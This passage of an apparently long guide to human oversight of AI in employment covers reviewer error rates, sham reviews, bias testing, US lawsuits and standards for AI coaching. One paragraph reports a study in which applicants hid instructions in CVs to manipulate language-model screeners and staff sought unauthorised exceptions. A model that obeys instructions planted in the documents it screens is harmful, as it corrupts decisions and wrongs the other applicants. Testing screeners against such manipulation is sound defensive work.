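| Errors after review | 80 (8%) | 62 (6.2%) |

The same reviewer reduces errors in the weaker system but adds them to the better one. Her review has no net effect on the number of errors when the AI's error rate, *e*, equals *f* / (*d* + *f*), which is about 7.1% here. Below that rate, the AI makes so few errors that she introduces more than she corrects.

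The same formula fits Chanda's results. With *e* at 12.5%, *d* at 33.7% and *f* at 10.4%, it gives an error rate of 17.4%, which matches the physicians' 82.6% accuracy with CORA.

The catch rate can also fall as the AI improves, because the errors that remain are harder to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people checking face recognition software that had wrongly matched different faces. At the strictest setting, the software made fewer of these errors, but reviewers caught them at less than half the rate they did at lower settings. If *d* fell by half in the example above, review would break even only at an AI error rate of about 13%. The reviewers were untrained, and trained examiners would probably do better, according to the paper. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that a catch rate measured on last year's model applies to this year's.

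A pilot needs cases with reliable answers to measure the three numbers. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, caution against treating human agreement as the truth. An employer that scores the AI by how often recruiters agree with it can't detect cases where both are wrong.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally. Suppose the 40 errors in the 4% example are all good applicants whom the AI rejected, and the reviewer's 48 mistakes all give weak applicants an interview. Review then rescues 26 good applicants but adds 48 unnecessary interviews. Many employers would accept that, even though the total number of errors has gone up. The case for review is even stronger with head scans, because a missed bleed is usually far worse than a false alarm.

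Under the rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), review is worthwhile if the drop in the error rate, multiplied by the loss from one error, exceeds the cost of one review. In the 10% example, review removes two errors per 100 cases. At three minutes a case, reviewing all 100 takes 300 minutes, or two and a half hours for each error avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whose loss the employer counts. A wrongly rejected applicant may lose a year's income, while the employer may lose almost nothing if the next candidate is as good.

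This calculation depends heavily on assumptions about the reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through an example in which fully checking a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking saves time whenever the error rate exceeds 4.5%, but only because the example assumes that a full check finds every error and introduces none.

An average error rate also hides unusual cases. The Dutch authority mentions people whose address field is empty because the state protects their address. An algorithm may misread the empty field as a warning sign. A reviewer who handles such cases well may barely change the error rate but still prevent serious harm. The formula also leaves out the value of having someone who can answer for the decision.

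### One reviewer or two

A second reviewer can help or hurt, depending on how the two opinions combine. Assume that both have the same illustrative skills and make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | AI wrong in 10% | AI wrong in 4% |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8.0% | 6.2% |
| Either of two can override | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Both must agree to override | 6.0% | 2.6% |

Letting either of two reviewers override the AI catches 88% of its errors, compared with 65% for a single reviewer, but nearly doubles the number of correct outputs that are wrongly overridden. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates wrong overrides but catches only 42% of errors. Requiring agreement suits decisions where a wrong override does as much harm as a missed error. For head scans, it is safer to let either doctor flag a problem.

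The same misleading evidence can fool both reviewers, so their agreement probably adds less than it would if they were independent. Requiring a second signature to reject the output also makes disagreement harder, and a tired reviewer may accept it to avoid the extra step. Reviewers may rely on each other, so they should record their views separately before comparing them.

### How many hours review takes

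If 2,000 people apply and each application takes three minutes to review, the whole review takes 100 hours. Somebody who can read carefully for five hours a day needs four working weeks to finish, and four such people need one week. The recruiter with five hours a week for 2,000 CVs has a twentieth of the time required.

If judging first doubles the time for each application, total review time rises to 200 hours. If an override requires two reviewers to agree, the second only needs to see the cases that the first wants to override. With a 10% error rate, that is about 11% of applications, which adds 11 hours.

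The three minutes should come from timing competent reviewers on realistic cases, including difficult ones. The Dutch Data Protection Authority doesn't name a standard time, because it depends on the decision, but recommends measuring it before launch. If there aren't enough reviewer hours, the honest options are to hire more reviewers, accept fewer applications, or admit that the software is deciding. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly argues that a decision doesn't belong in an approval queue if a competent reviewer has too little time for it.

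### Sending reviewers the suspect cases

Reviewing only some cases saves hours and can also reduce errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in 4% of the same 2,000 applications, or 80 cases, and a warning system flags 200 applications that contain half of these errors. The AI is then wrong in 20% of the flagged cases, well above the break-even rate.

The reviewer misses 14 of those 40 errors and spoils 8 correct outputs, and the other 40 errors remain in the cases she never sees. The total is 62 errors, or 3.1%, after ten hours of work. Reviewing everything would take 100 hours and leave 124 errors. These figures are again illustrative, but they show why reviewing fewer cases can be better when the flags are good.

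*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tested a way to find hiring decisions that bias may have changed. The method scores an applicant, replaces the features that reveal or stand in for sex, race or age with those of the favoured group, and scores the applicant again. Barach counts a rejected applicant as harmed if the second score is high enough to advance them.

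In the main test, 0.9% of decisions were harmful in this sense. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score found 55% of them, compared with 6% for a random selection. Applied to 2,000 applications, these rates would mean 18 harmed applicants:

| Applications reviewed | Hours at three minutes each | Harmed applicants among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (1%) | 1 | 9 |
| 100 (5%) | 5 | 10 |
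| 680 (34%) | 34 | 14 |
| 1,080 (54%) | 54 | 16 |

The reviewer reaches many of the problem cases in the first hour, but reaching the rest takes much longer. She would also have to recognise the problem in each case, so she would correct fewer than the table shows.

The test is partly circular because Barach defines harm by the method's own second score. The software could therefore list all 18 rejections that the change reversed, and a reviewer could read them in under an hour. So the results measure how well the size of the change ranks those cases, not how many victims of discrimination a reviewer would find.

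The data also limit the findings. Barach trained the scoring models instead of auditing a commercial product. The main dataset contains census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application. The other dataset covers criminal defendants. In the census test, women advanced at 8% of the men's rate, a far larger gap than at Jobindex. The method also misses any stand-in for race or sex that nobody has specified. Even after Barach reversed every flagged decision, women advanced at 45% of the men's rate, partly because education and working hours were linked to the protected traits. Barach treats a flag as a reason for human review, not as proof of discrimination.

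Reviewers therefore need some unflagged cases too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefits. Checking only flagged cases brought 17 to 21 jurisdictions to the study's target, depending on how reliably the AI flagged errors. Adding ordinary review raised that to 25 to 27. An employer could spend five more hours reviewing 100 random unflagged applications, and use the results to estimate how many errors the flags miss.

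Reviewing only some applications has legal consequences in hiring. Some designs, such as the one in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), let software decide the clearest acceptances and rejections and send uncertain cases to people, up to a maximum workload. The software then rejects the lowest-ranked applicants without human review. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK regulator, the ICO, expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision on every candidate or to apply the safeguards for automated decisions. An employer that reviews only suspect cases should plan for those safeguards from the start.

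### Signs of a sham review

Time per case is the easiest sign to check. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That totals about 100 hours, enough time to review 2,000 applications at three minutes each. Cigna's system let doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. The company defended it as a standard review similar to those of other insurers, according to Healthcare Dive. In March 2025 a federal court let a class action over the system proceed, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025).

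The ICO describes a manager who looks properly at candidates with a green score but only glances at those with a red score before rejecting them. Her average review time might still look acceptable, so employers should measure the time spent on rejections separately. The ICO also found that most employers it dealt with believed their tools only supported decisions, while the evidence indicated that the tools were making them.

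A near-zero override rate is another sign that the reviewer isn't really reviewing, as long as the AI has a known error rate to compare it with. In the 4% example, she would override about 7% of outputs, rightly or wrongly. If she has overridden none in 500 cases, she is almost certainly not reviewing, but none in 20 proves little. Planted test cases can show whether she is catching errors. A high override rate doesn't prove that she is reviewing well, because she may be overriding correct outputs.

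Missing or interchangeable reasons suggest that nobody looked at the case. The patient in ProPublica's story grew suspicious because his denial was so vague. Since a language model can now write a fluent reason for any decision, a long, polished reason doesn't show that a person reviewed the case. A useful reason includes a fact from the file, preferably one that doesn't appear in the AI's output.

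Targets can make even a capable reviewer stop disagreeing with the AI. A daily quota does this indirectly, because accepting an output is usually faster than investigating it. STAT's *Denied by AI* describes a more direct case. NaviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need nursing-home care. STAT reported that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who didn't follow the predictions closely risked dismissal. Under an overall target like this, extra days for one patient have to be offset by fewer days for others.

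NaviHealth told Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, that the tool was a guide and did not determine coverage. The families suing UnitedHealth allege in their *Amended Complaint* (2024) that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the tool. The court has not decided whether that is true, but STAT (2026) reported in March that the court had ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how NaviHealth trained staff to use the algorithm and assessed them on it. An ethics committee can ask for the same kinds of documents about its own reviewers. If their appraisals count disagreeing with the AI as an error, a written policy that allows them to disagree will have little effect.

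## Hiring, promotion and dismissal

A reviewer can correct only the outputs she sees, so employers have to decide, for each stage of employment, what the software may do alone, what staff must do themselves and what to test first. The division of work below is stricter than most laws require, but a fairly small HR team could follow it.

| Stage | What AI may do | What staff must do | What to test first |
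|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Search databases, suggest people, draft messages | Set the criteria, search beyond the suggestions, send the messages | Whether the people it suggests resemble the qualified people available |
| CV ranking | Propose a reading order, list evidence for each requirement | Decide whom to reject, read some CVs from the bottom | Selection rates by group, swapped names, the order of CVs |
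| Interviews | Ask set questions, transcribe answers | Judge the answers, offer a human interviewer | Transcription errors by accent, and who drops out |
| Promotion | List everyone who meets the published criteria | Compare the candidates and choose | Whether the list misses part-timers or people back from leave |
| Performance monitoring | Flag unusual results | Find the cause and hear the employee | How many flags are false, by task and group |
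| Dismissal | Gather records | Build the case and decide | Whether the case holds up without the score |

### Sourcing

Sourcing tools influence who hears about a job. Workday's Fetch feature, for example, surfaces past applicants for recruiters, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A past applicant whom such a tool overlooks never learns about the vacancy, so she can't complain about being overlooked.

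Comparing the people these tools suggest with the people available is a better test than counting replies. Zhao and Wei warn that data on behaviour mixes up who saw a job, who wanted it and who was qualified for it. If women make up 40% of the qualified people in a database but 25% of the tool's suggestions, the recruiter should find out why before she contacts anyone. She should also keep searching by hand, which brought the contacts at Jobindex closer to balance.

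### How a ranking rejects people nobody reads

Suppose 400 people apply for a job and software ranks them. A recruiter reads from the top and stops at number 45, when she has found eight people worth interviewing. Once she has filled the job, the system emails a rejection to everyone else. She made every formal decision, but 355 people lost their chance because the software ranked them too low for her to reach their applications.

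Her authority to overrule the ranking doesn't help the 355 people whose files she never opened. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) describes the same risk, that employers using match scores from Eightfold, a hiring platform, might never review lower-ranked candidates. According to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026), the applicant who sued Workday says its software screened him out of more than 100 jobs before employers considered him.

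If an employer has 60 applicants, the simplest remedy is to read every CV. An employer with 4,000 can decide in advance how far down the AI's ranking the recruiter will read, and have the recruiter also read a random sample of CVs from below that point. If many candidates in the sample are good, the ranking isn't working and the recruiter should keep reading.

### An audit of a CV sorter in use

AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for academic jobs, offers hiring committees a tool that only suggests the order in which to read CVs. A committee member marks a few CVs as relevant or irrelevant, and the tool reorders the pile after each mark. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at AcademicTransfer, audited the tool in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*. They used 300 CVs that a language model had written for one real vacancy, half of them relevant. No human readers took part, so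 the audit tested the ranking but not how committees use it.

A committee following the trained tool's order would find 95% of the relevant candidates after reading 49% of the pile, compared with 95% of the pile in an arbitrary order.

This supports reading CVs in the tool's order, but stopping halfway is still risky. A committee that stopped at 49% would have read 147 CVs and found 143 of the 150 relevant candidates. The other seven would be among the 153 unread CVs, and reading 50 of those at random would find about two of them. Still, a committee that stopped at the same point in an alphabetical pile would miss about 76 relevant candidates, so the tool helps most when the committee was never going to read every CV.

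Mohammadi and colleagues also found that their test had been too easy. The language model had written longer CVs for stronger candidates, so sorting by length alone put the 75 best candidates in the top 75 places. They generated a second set of CVs with similar lengths, and the tool still came close to the best possible order. But in that set, counting mentions of the conferences and journals named in the advert separated strong from weak candidates almost perfectly. An employer can run the same check when a vendor presents an accuracy figure. If sorting the same CVs by length or keywords does nearly as well, the figure is poor evidence that the model can assess qualifications.

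The audit also found a fault in the button that suggested which CV to mark next. It picked the CVs for which the model's predictions were least certain, a common way to train a model with few examples. In simulations with 120 marks, the committee then had to read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant candidates, compared with 65% if it marked none. Only 22 of the 120 suggested CVs were relevant, so the committee spent most of its marking time on CVs it could have left until last. AcademicTransfer changed the button and now advises reviewers to mark about two dozen CVs from across the range and then stop.

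Real candidate pools usually contain fewer good candidates. When Mohammadi and colleagues reduced the share of relevant candidates to 10%, a committee found 95% of them after going through 16% of the pool, though the ranking was further from ideal.

### Whether a language model can judge a CV

Roy and colleagues audited general language models used as screeners. They wrote 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India. Some versions lacked required qualifications and others had added preferred ones, so the researchers knew which version of each CV should score higher. They then had four models judge the CVs in six formats, including pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a comparison of two candidates.

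Scores out of 100 were the most sensitive to changes in qualifications, while pass/fail decisions often stayed the same. The model MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's CV an average score of 72, which fell to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications. When asked for a pass/fail decision, it shortlisted both versions every time.

The models also checked requirements one at a time and detected 26% to 87% of the missing ones, depending on the model. A recruiter therefore still has to verify such a checklist against the CV.

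All four models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. When it came first, two of the models chose the weaker candidate more than half the time. An employer that uses such comparisons should run each pair in both orders and have a person review any pair where the results differ.

Scores aren't comparable between models either. The cut-off that best matched a model's own pass/fail decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models. If a vendor replaces its model and the employer keeps the old pass mark, different people may pass even though nobody changed the hiring policy.

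Roy and colleagues also tested manipulation by applicants who put instructions in their CVs and by staff who request exceptions they have no right to grant. Separating CV text from instructions and enforcing permissions made manipulation much less successful, but didn't eliminate it. Employers should ask vendors for the results of such tests.

### AI interviewers with human judges

Software has a better record at asking interview questions. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm hiring for customer service jobs in the Philippines and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters judged all the interviews and made every hiring decision, with the help of a standard test.

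Applicants assigned to an AI interviewer received 12% more job offers than those who had a human interviewer. They were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job 30 days later. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally.

Judging by the transcripts, one reason may be that the AI drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision, which the recruiters then weighed. This fits the earlier finding that reviewers do better when they have good information.

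The study is large and randomised, so it is better evidence than most on hiring. But it covered entry-level jobs with fairly standard questions, and staying for 30 days doesn't show that someone does the job well. People scored the answers, so the study doesn't support using software to score them. An employer that wants to copy the design should first check how well the software transcribes its applicants' accents. It should also offer a human interviewer to anyone who asks, since a speech impairment could make an AI interview impossible.

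### What unaided recruiters do

A fair assessment of AI screening has to compare it with human screening, which is often done by tired people reading many CVs. In a 2004 experiment that Roy and colleagues cite, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to US employers. CVs with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names. Other researchers have documented discrimination in private-sector hiring in India.

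Recruiters are also inconsistent. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that committees usually read applications alphabetically or by date, so a strong candidate whose application comes last gets a tired reader. Managers don't reliably improve hiring when they overrule hiring tests, since the study of these exceptions linked them to shorter job tenures.

Software is also easier to test. An employer can run the same CV through a ranker under two different names, while a recruiter would remember the first version. If the test reveals a problem, fixing one system is simpler than changing the habits of 200 managers.

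However, an error in software spreads further than one recruiter's bias. The National Law Review calls human bias "retail" and algorithmic bias "wholesale." A prejudiced recruiter harms the people who apply to her, but a popular ranker can mark down the same applicant at every company that uses it. The Jobindex results also showed that recruiters are not always more biased than software.

An employer can't assume that AI is fairer than human decision-makers, or the reverse. To get a baseline, it should run the same bias test on its past human decisions as on the new tool. There is better evidence for using AI to rank CVs and conduct interviews than for letting it decide. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded established that software can safely make the final hiring decision.

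### A bias test with numbers

The usual test for adverse impact starts by comparing selection rates. If 600 men apply and 120 advance, their rate is 20%. If 400 women apply and 60 advance, theirs is 15%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.75. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, so a screening tool that produced these rates would fail.

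The ratio can mislead when few people apply, and also when very many do:

| Applicants | Men who advance | Women who advance | Ratio | Chance of a gap this large from a tool that treats both alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 men, 20 women | 6 (20%) | 3 (15%) | 0.75 | High |
| 600 men, 400 women | 120 (20%) | 60 (15%) | 0.75 | About 4% |
| 6,000 men, 4,000 women | 1,200 (20%) | 720 (18%) | 0.90 | About 1% |

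In the smallest group, one more successful woman would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 1. Even if a tool gave every man and woman the same 20% chance of success, women's success rate would fall below four-fifths of men's in more than a third of groups this size. The employer should pool many similar vacancies before drawing a conclusion.

In the largest group, the tool passes the four-fifths test, but the gap between men and women is unlikely to be due to chance. If women had advanced at the same rate as men, 80 more women would have advanced. An employer should therefore look at the ratio, how likely such a gap is to arise by chance, and the number of people affected.

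It should also test each stage as well as the whole process. If the ranking, the interview and the final choice each have a ratio of 0.85, every stage passes, but the overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.61.

Selection rates can show a gap between men and women, but not its cause. The men who applied may have had more relevant experience, or the software may have marked down career breaks. A name-swap test checks only whether the name affects the score. The tester changes nothing but the name on each CV and scores it again, so any difference in score comes from the name. The test also works with few applicants, because it compares each CV with a copy of itself.

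When Mohammadi and colleagues swapped names, scores changed by about 0.6 points out of 100, close to the effect of changing a phone number. The tool is designed to remove names before scoring, which may explain much of why the effect was so small. However, they also found that a middle initial was enough to stop the tool from recognising a name.

Roy and colleagues found no significant average difference in scores between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other surnames, but individual results could still differ sharply. After they removed two qualifications from one CV, a model gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. With that model's best-fitting cut-off of 73, only the second would have advanced. Other differences went the opposite way, so they could cancel out in an average. Testers should count how many people cross the cut-off when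 their name is changed, as well as measure the average change in score.

A tool can pass a name-swap test and still put women at a disadvantage. If it deducts points for career breaks, which more women have, changing "Anna" to "Adam" leaves the break in place and the score unchanged. Only a comparison of men's and women's selection rates would reveal the gap. The employer can then remove the breaks from the CVs, score them again and see whether the gap closes.

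New York City requires an annual independent bias audit of AI tools for hiring and promotion, and employers must publish the results. In December 2025 the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines, according to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026). Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

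### Promotion, monitoring and dismissal

Much less research covers what happens after someone is hired, so the advice here relies more on reasoning than on trials.

In promotion, AI is most useful for widening the field. Software can list everyone who meets the published criteria, including people their managers would never have considered. Predicting "potential" is riskier, because a model trained on past promotions learns whom managers used to favour, and its scores may make those preferences look neutral. The number of candidates is also small. If 12 people compete for two posts, no ratio can show whether the tool is fair, so the panel has to justify each choice by referring to the candidate's work.

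Monitoring tools have a different problem because serious misconduct is rare. In a company of 1,000 employees, 20 might have a performance problem. A tool that catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 16 people correctly and 49 wrongly, so about three out of four flagged employees would have done nothing wrong. A manager who treats a flag as proof would usually be mistaken, so she should first ask what else could explain it. For example, a call-centre worker with the longest calls may be getting the hardest customers.

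For a dismissal, the employer can remove the software's score from the file and ask a second manager whether the remaining evidence justifies the decision. If it doesn't, the dismissal effectively rests on the score. California's SB 947 calls for similar independent verification, but this check is worth doing anywhere.

An employer testing layoffs for bias should compare the rates at which groups lose their jobs, as well as the rates at which they keep them. If it lays off 5% of men and 10% of women, the ratio of the shares who keep their jobs, 90% to 95%, is a reassuring 0.95, even though women are losing their jobs at twice the rate of men. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut that carry out mass layoffs have had to tell the state whether AI or other technology contributed to them. Employers can answer accurately only if they kept records at the time of how they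 used the software.

### US federal policy on disparate impact

Under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended it to. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Applicants must first show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative that would disadvantage the group less.

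The Trump administration wants to narrow this kind of claim. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. Under its approach, selection procedures would be presumed job-related, and an employer could defend them by showing that they rationally serve a valid purpose. Applicants would need, from the start, specific evidence of what caused the disparity, which would be hard for people who have never seen their scores to provide.

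The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still be liable, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. Claims by private individuals and claims under state law also remain possible, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In September, 14 state attorneys general jointly said they would keep enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine.

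Federal enforcement is nevertheless weakening. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July, the administration also moved to stop collecting employers' yearly reports on workforce demographics, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Employers should keep testing because applicants and states can still sue.

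Responding to a bad result also carries legal risk. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.75 should therefore look for a criterion that doesn't predict performance and remove it for everyone, rather than add points to women's scores. This is safest before launch, when no candidate has a result to lose.

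### Who is liable: Workday and Eightfold

*Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, is one of two lawsuits that could decide how much responsibility vendors share with employers. Applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and argue that a vendor acts as the employer's agent when it does part of the employer's screening. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 the judge dismissed part of the case but let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

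On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and refuse the larger classes the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny, which read the filings, reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that customers switch on and configure the features, that customers' recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

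Workday also notes that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data handed over in the case do not include it. An employer may also have no record of applicants' ages. It can ask applicants to volunteer their age, sex and race, and store the answers where recruiters and the ranker can't see them. It should also record which features were turned on for each vacancy.

If Workday's argument succeeds, applicants can still sue the employers, who on that argument made the decisions. Connecticut law has barred employers since October from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

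The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, argue that Eightfold works like a credit agency because it compiles data about applicants and sells employers a score. If they are right, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would give applicants a right to know about the report and dispute mistakes in it. The case doesn't depend on proving bias. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the platform allegedly labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before any human had read their applications.

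In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the act doesn't cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Much may depend on where the data came from, because the argument is stronger for a CV that an applicant uploaded than for a profile collected elsewhere without her knowledge. In October, Mills still described the legal question as open.

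A win for the plaintiffs would affect employers too. Bloomberg Government explains that duties under the act can apply whenever a hiring decision draws on data from a consumer report, whether a recruiter or a model makes the decision. An employer could then owe applicants notices even if its ranking tool were perfectly fair.

Employers' contracts with AI vendors may also leave them with most of the bill for a legal claim. According to the National Law Review, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, often at the monthly subscription fee, and only 17% guarantee that their product complies with regulations. If an employer pays $3,000 a month and the cap is one month's fee, the employer would have to cover $497,000 of a $500,000 settlement. Before signing, employers should negotiate a higher cap for discrimination and privacy claims and a right to the scores and logs they would need to defend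 themselves.

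## AI coaching for employees and clients

An employee whose manager keeps overruling her in meetings could get several kinds of help. An adviser would tell her what to say. Her manager sets her goals and judges whether she meets them. A therapist might treat the anxiety that keeps her awake the night before a meeting. A coach would ask what she wants from the meetings, what she has tried and what she will do differently at the next one, and leave the decision to her.

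The International Coaching Federation (ICF), a professional body for coaches, defines coaching in its *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) as a creative partnership that makes clients think and encourages them to fulfil their potential at work and in private life. Human coaches often have a second profession, so ICF has rules for switching roles. Under ICF's *Insights and Considerations for Ethics* (2025), a commentary on its ethics code, a doctor who also coaches doesn't prescribe medicines in a coaching session. Before giving medical advice, she says that she is now speaking as a doctor and agrees the change with the client.

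A chatbot can go from a coaching question to a diagnosis within one reply without telling the user. An employer can instruct it to label advice as advice and to decline medical and legal questions, but should test whether it follows these instructions.

### What the human does in each arrangement

ICF's *Coaching + AI* divides the field into coach-led, hybrid and AI-led coaching. In practice, the roles look roughly like this:

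| Arrangement | What the AI does | What the human coach does |
|---|---|---|
| Coach-led | Organises notes, suggests exercises, sends reminders | Holds every session and decides which AI output to use |
| Hybrid | Talks to the client before or between sessions | Sets goals with the client, follows up on the AI conversations, takes over difficult subjects |
| AI-led | Holds every conversation | Tests the system beforehand and takes referrals, if the employer has hired a coach at all |

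Writers use "hybrid" loosely. *Hybrid human-AI coaching* (Eijkenboom, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to a customer service tool that supports coaches without replacing them. This kind of tool is classed as coach-led in the table above.

The amount of human attention also varies within hybrid coaching. ICF's *AI Coaching Where Are We* (2026), notes from an event, describes a client who talks to an AI agent for 15 to 20 minutes before the human session while the coach observes. The coach can correct a bad answer almost at once, but she spends as much time watching as she would have coaching, so this design doesn't make coaching cheaper.

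Using the AI between sessions saves more of the coach's time. *Coaching at the Intersection of Technology and Human Connection*, a report by the US board that certifies health coaches (NBHWC), describes research presented at a 2026 summit, which found that clients often liked AI tools for reminders and reflection between sessions, while coaches were more cautious. Their caution is reasonable, because a coach can't correct the AI's mistakes in conversations she never sees. The client could choose which conversations to show her.

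Coaches may be unsure of their role when their firm introduces AI coaching. Bozer and Kotte found this when they interviewed 12 coaches for *AI in the Coach's Chair* (2026), all at an Asian coaching firm where management had made that decision. The coaches defended what they thought only humans could offer, such as empathy. They also experimented with the AI and worked out ways to combine it with their own sessions. One small study is thin evidence, but an employer can avoid much of this confusion by defining each role in writing before launch.

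### ICF's standards and whom they bind

The 2024 framework covers AI that coaches clients directly. Many of its requirements come in a basic and an advanced version:

| Subject | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The system tells the client before coaching starts that it isn't human | It repeats this in every session |
| Limits | It states its limits before coaching starts | It also states them during use, when relevant |
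| Access to data | The provider documents who on its own staff can see client data, and what access users have | The provider publishes a list of everyone who may have access and where it stores the data |
| Human coach | The system explains how to find one | The client can book or reach one through the system |
| Mental health | The system warns that it isn't meant for mental health and says where to get help | It also looks for signs of risk and, if it finds any, explains its limits |

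The client must also agree to AI coaching after the system has told her that no human will take part.

The basic level of ICF's framework gives employees little protection from their employer. ICF's definition of a "user" includes an organisation that buys the system, so a vendor could arguably meet the basic data requirement while letting the employer read transcripts, as long as it documented this. Even an advanced system doesn't have to alert a person about mental health concerns. Under the framework, systems should also periodically assess the client's emotional state where the law allows. An employer in the EU should check this against the ban on emotion recognition at work, especially if the AI coach listens to the employee's voice.

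None of these requirements binds vendors, who can choose which ones to meet and either certify their own systems or hire someone to do it.

ICF's ethics code binds its coaches, who cannot opt out of any part of it. Standard 2.5, new in the version in force since April 2025, requires coaches to meet their ethical duties when they use any technology, including AI. According to ICF's commentary, a coach must research a tool's risks before proposing it and get the client's informed consent. Clients can complain to ICF about a coach who doesn't. Members of several other coaching bodies have agreed to follow *The Global Code of Ethics*, which also mentions AI. But an employer that buys a chatbot directly may have no contact with anyone these codes cover. Data protection and employment law still apply to the employer, but coaching itself is unregulated, as ICF notes in its commentary.

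In September 2025 ICF added guidelines on acceptable use and client protection, but its page for the *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Client Protection Guidelines* is open only to members. The clients whom the guidelines protect therefore can't read them there. A maker of coaching software summarises them in *ICF AI guidelines and the coaching platform*. By this account, coaches should:

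- tell clients about any use of AI and put it in the coaching agreement
- keep names and other identifying details out of AI systems
- prefer "sequestered" models, which keep data within the coach's own environment
- check AI output before using it, and remain responsible for every decision
- never use AI to diagnose clients, replace their own judgement or communicate with clients.

The summary comes from a company promoting its own product's compliance, so it may not be exact. The rule against AI communicating with clients is also hard to reconcile with ICF's framework for chatbots that do so. Perhaps the guidelines cover only the tools human coaches use in their practice.

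An employer can make up for much of this in its contract with the vendor. If the contract lists the framework's advanced-level requirements, the vendor has to meet them. The contract should also ban giving the employer transcripts and set a minimum group size for reports, the two protections that the framework lacks.

### What the trials measured

Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*, reported two ten-month randomised trials of equivalent design, one of human coaches and one of an AI chatbot. Both kinds of coaching helped clients reach their goals significantly more than the control condition did. However, neither trial randomised participants between a human coach and the chatbot, so differences between the two groups of participants could hide a real difference between the coaches or create a false one.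 The study is also mostly of historical interest because the chatbot predates ChatGPT.

A more recent trial used a modern language model but no human coach. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the UK and the US to three groups. Participants each set three career goals for the coming month. One group typed in its goals, and another first answered written questions about its work, energy and priorities. The third group discussed the same subjects for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Two weeks later, participants rated their own progress.

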